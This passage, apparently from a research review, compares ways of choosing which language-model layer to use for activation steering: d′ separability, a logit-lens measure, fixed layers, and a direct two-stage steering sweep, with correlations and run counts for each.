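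This result is weaker evidence against d′ than against classifier accuracy. A classifier fitted in 2,304 dimensions can separate almost anything, and accuracies above 93% differ too little to rank layers well. d′ on the difference-of-means line might have ranked them better. Billa's own test of refusal in a small Llama model supports that possibility. Across layers, the accuracy with which the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless requests had a correlation of 0.945 with the effect of steering.

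Billa's alternative uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer. This step normally turns the last activation into a score for every token. At each layer, Billa calculates the share of prompts for which the correct word already has the highest score. The measure requires no training and, unlike separability, tests whether the activation points towards an output the model can produce.

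For four of five tasks, the layer with the highest share was either the best layer for steering or had an effect within 0.4% of the best. For geography, the final layer had the highest share, but steering there did almost nothing. Excluding the final layer solved this. Across layers, the measure had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 with the steering effect, but both the measure and the effect tend to rise with depth. After adjustment for depth, the pooled correlation was 0.51. The steering vectors for two of the tasks came from only three and four target prompts, so those results are fragile.

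Billa compared his choices with fixed layers, with very different results depending on the layer. Steering at the middle layer had almost no effect on any task. Always steering at layer 24, the second to last, achieved between 79% and 100% of the best layer's effect, depending on the task, which was nearly as much as the logit lens achieved.

The logit lens requires a known correct token, so it doesn't transfer easily to the behaviours in *Sweep Less, Steer More*. In balanced multiple-choice data, the answer that shows the behaviour is A half the time and B the other half. A good steering vector should then favour neither letter, so the logit lens has no target token. In free text, many words can express the same behaviour. d′ can be computed in both cases because it needs only positive and negative examples. Neither paper tests the other's measure on its own tasks.

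The safest option is still to measure the effect of steering directly. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) first steers at every layer with strengths of −1 and 1 and finds the layer where the two results differ most. It then tests the nine layers around that layer with strengths from −2 to 2 and picks the one with the largest combined gain in both directions. In a model with 32 layers, this takes about 120 steered runs, compared with 5 or 15 for selection by d′. The first stage alone takes 64 runs and would reveal the error in a case like corrigibility in Qwen, where the layers with the highest d′ are about ten layers too late.
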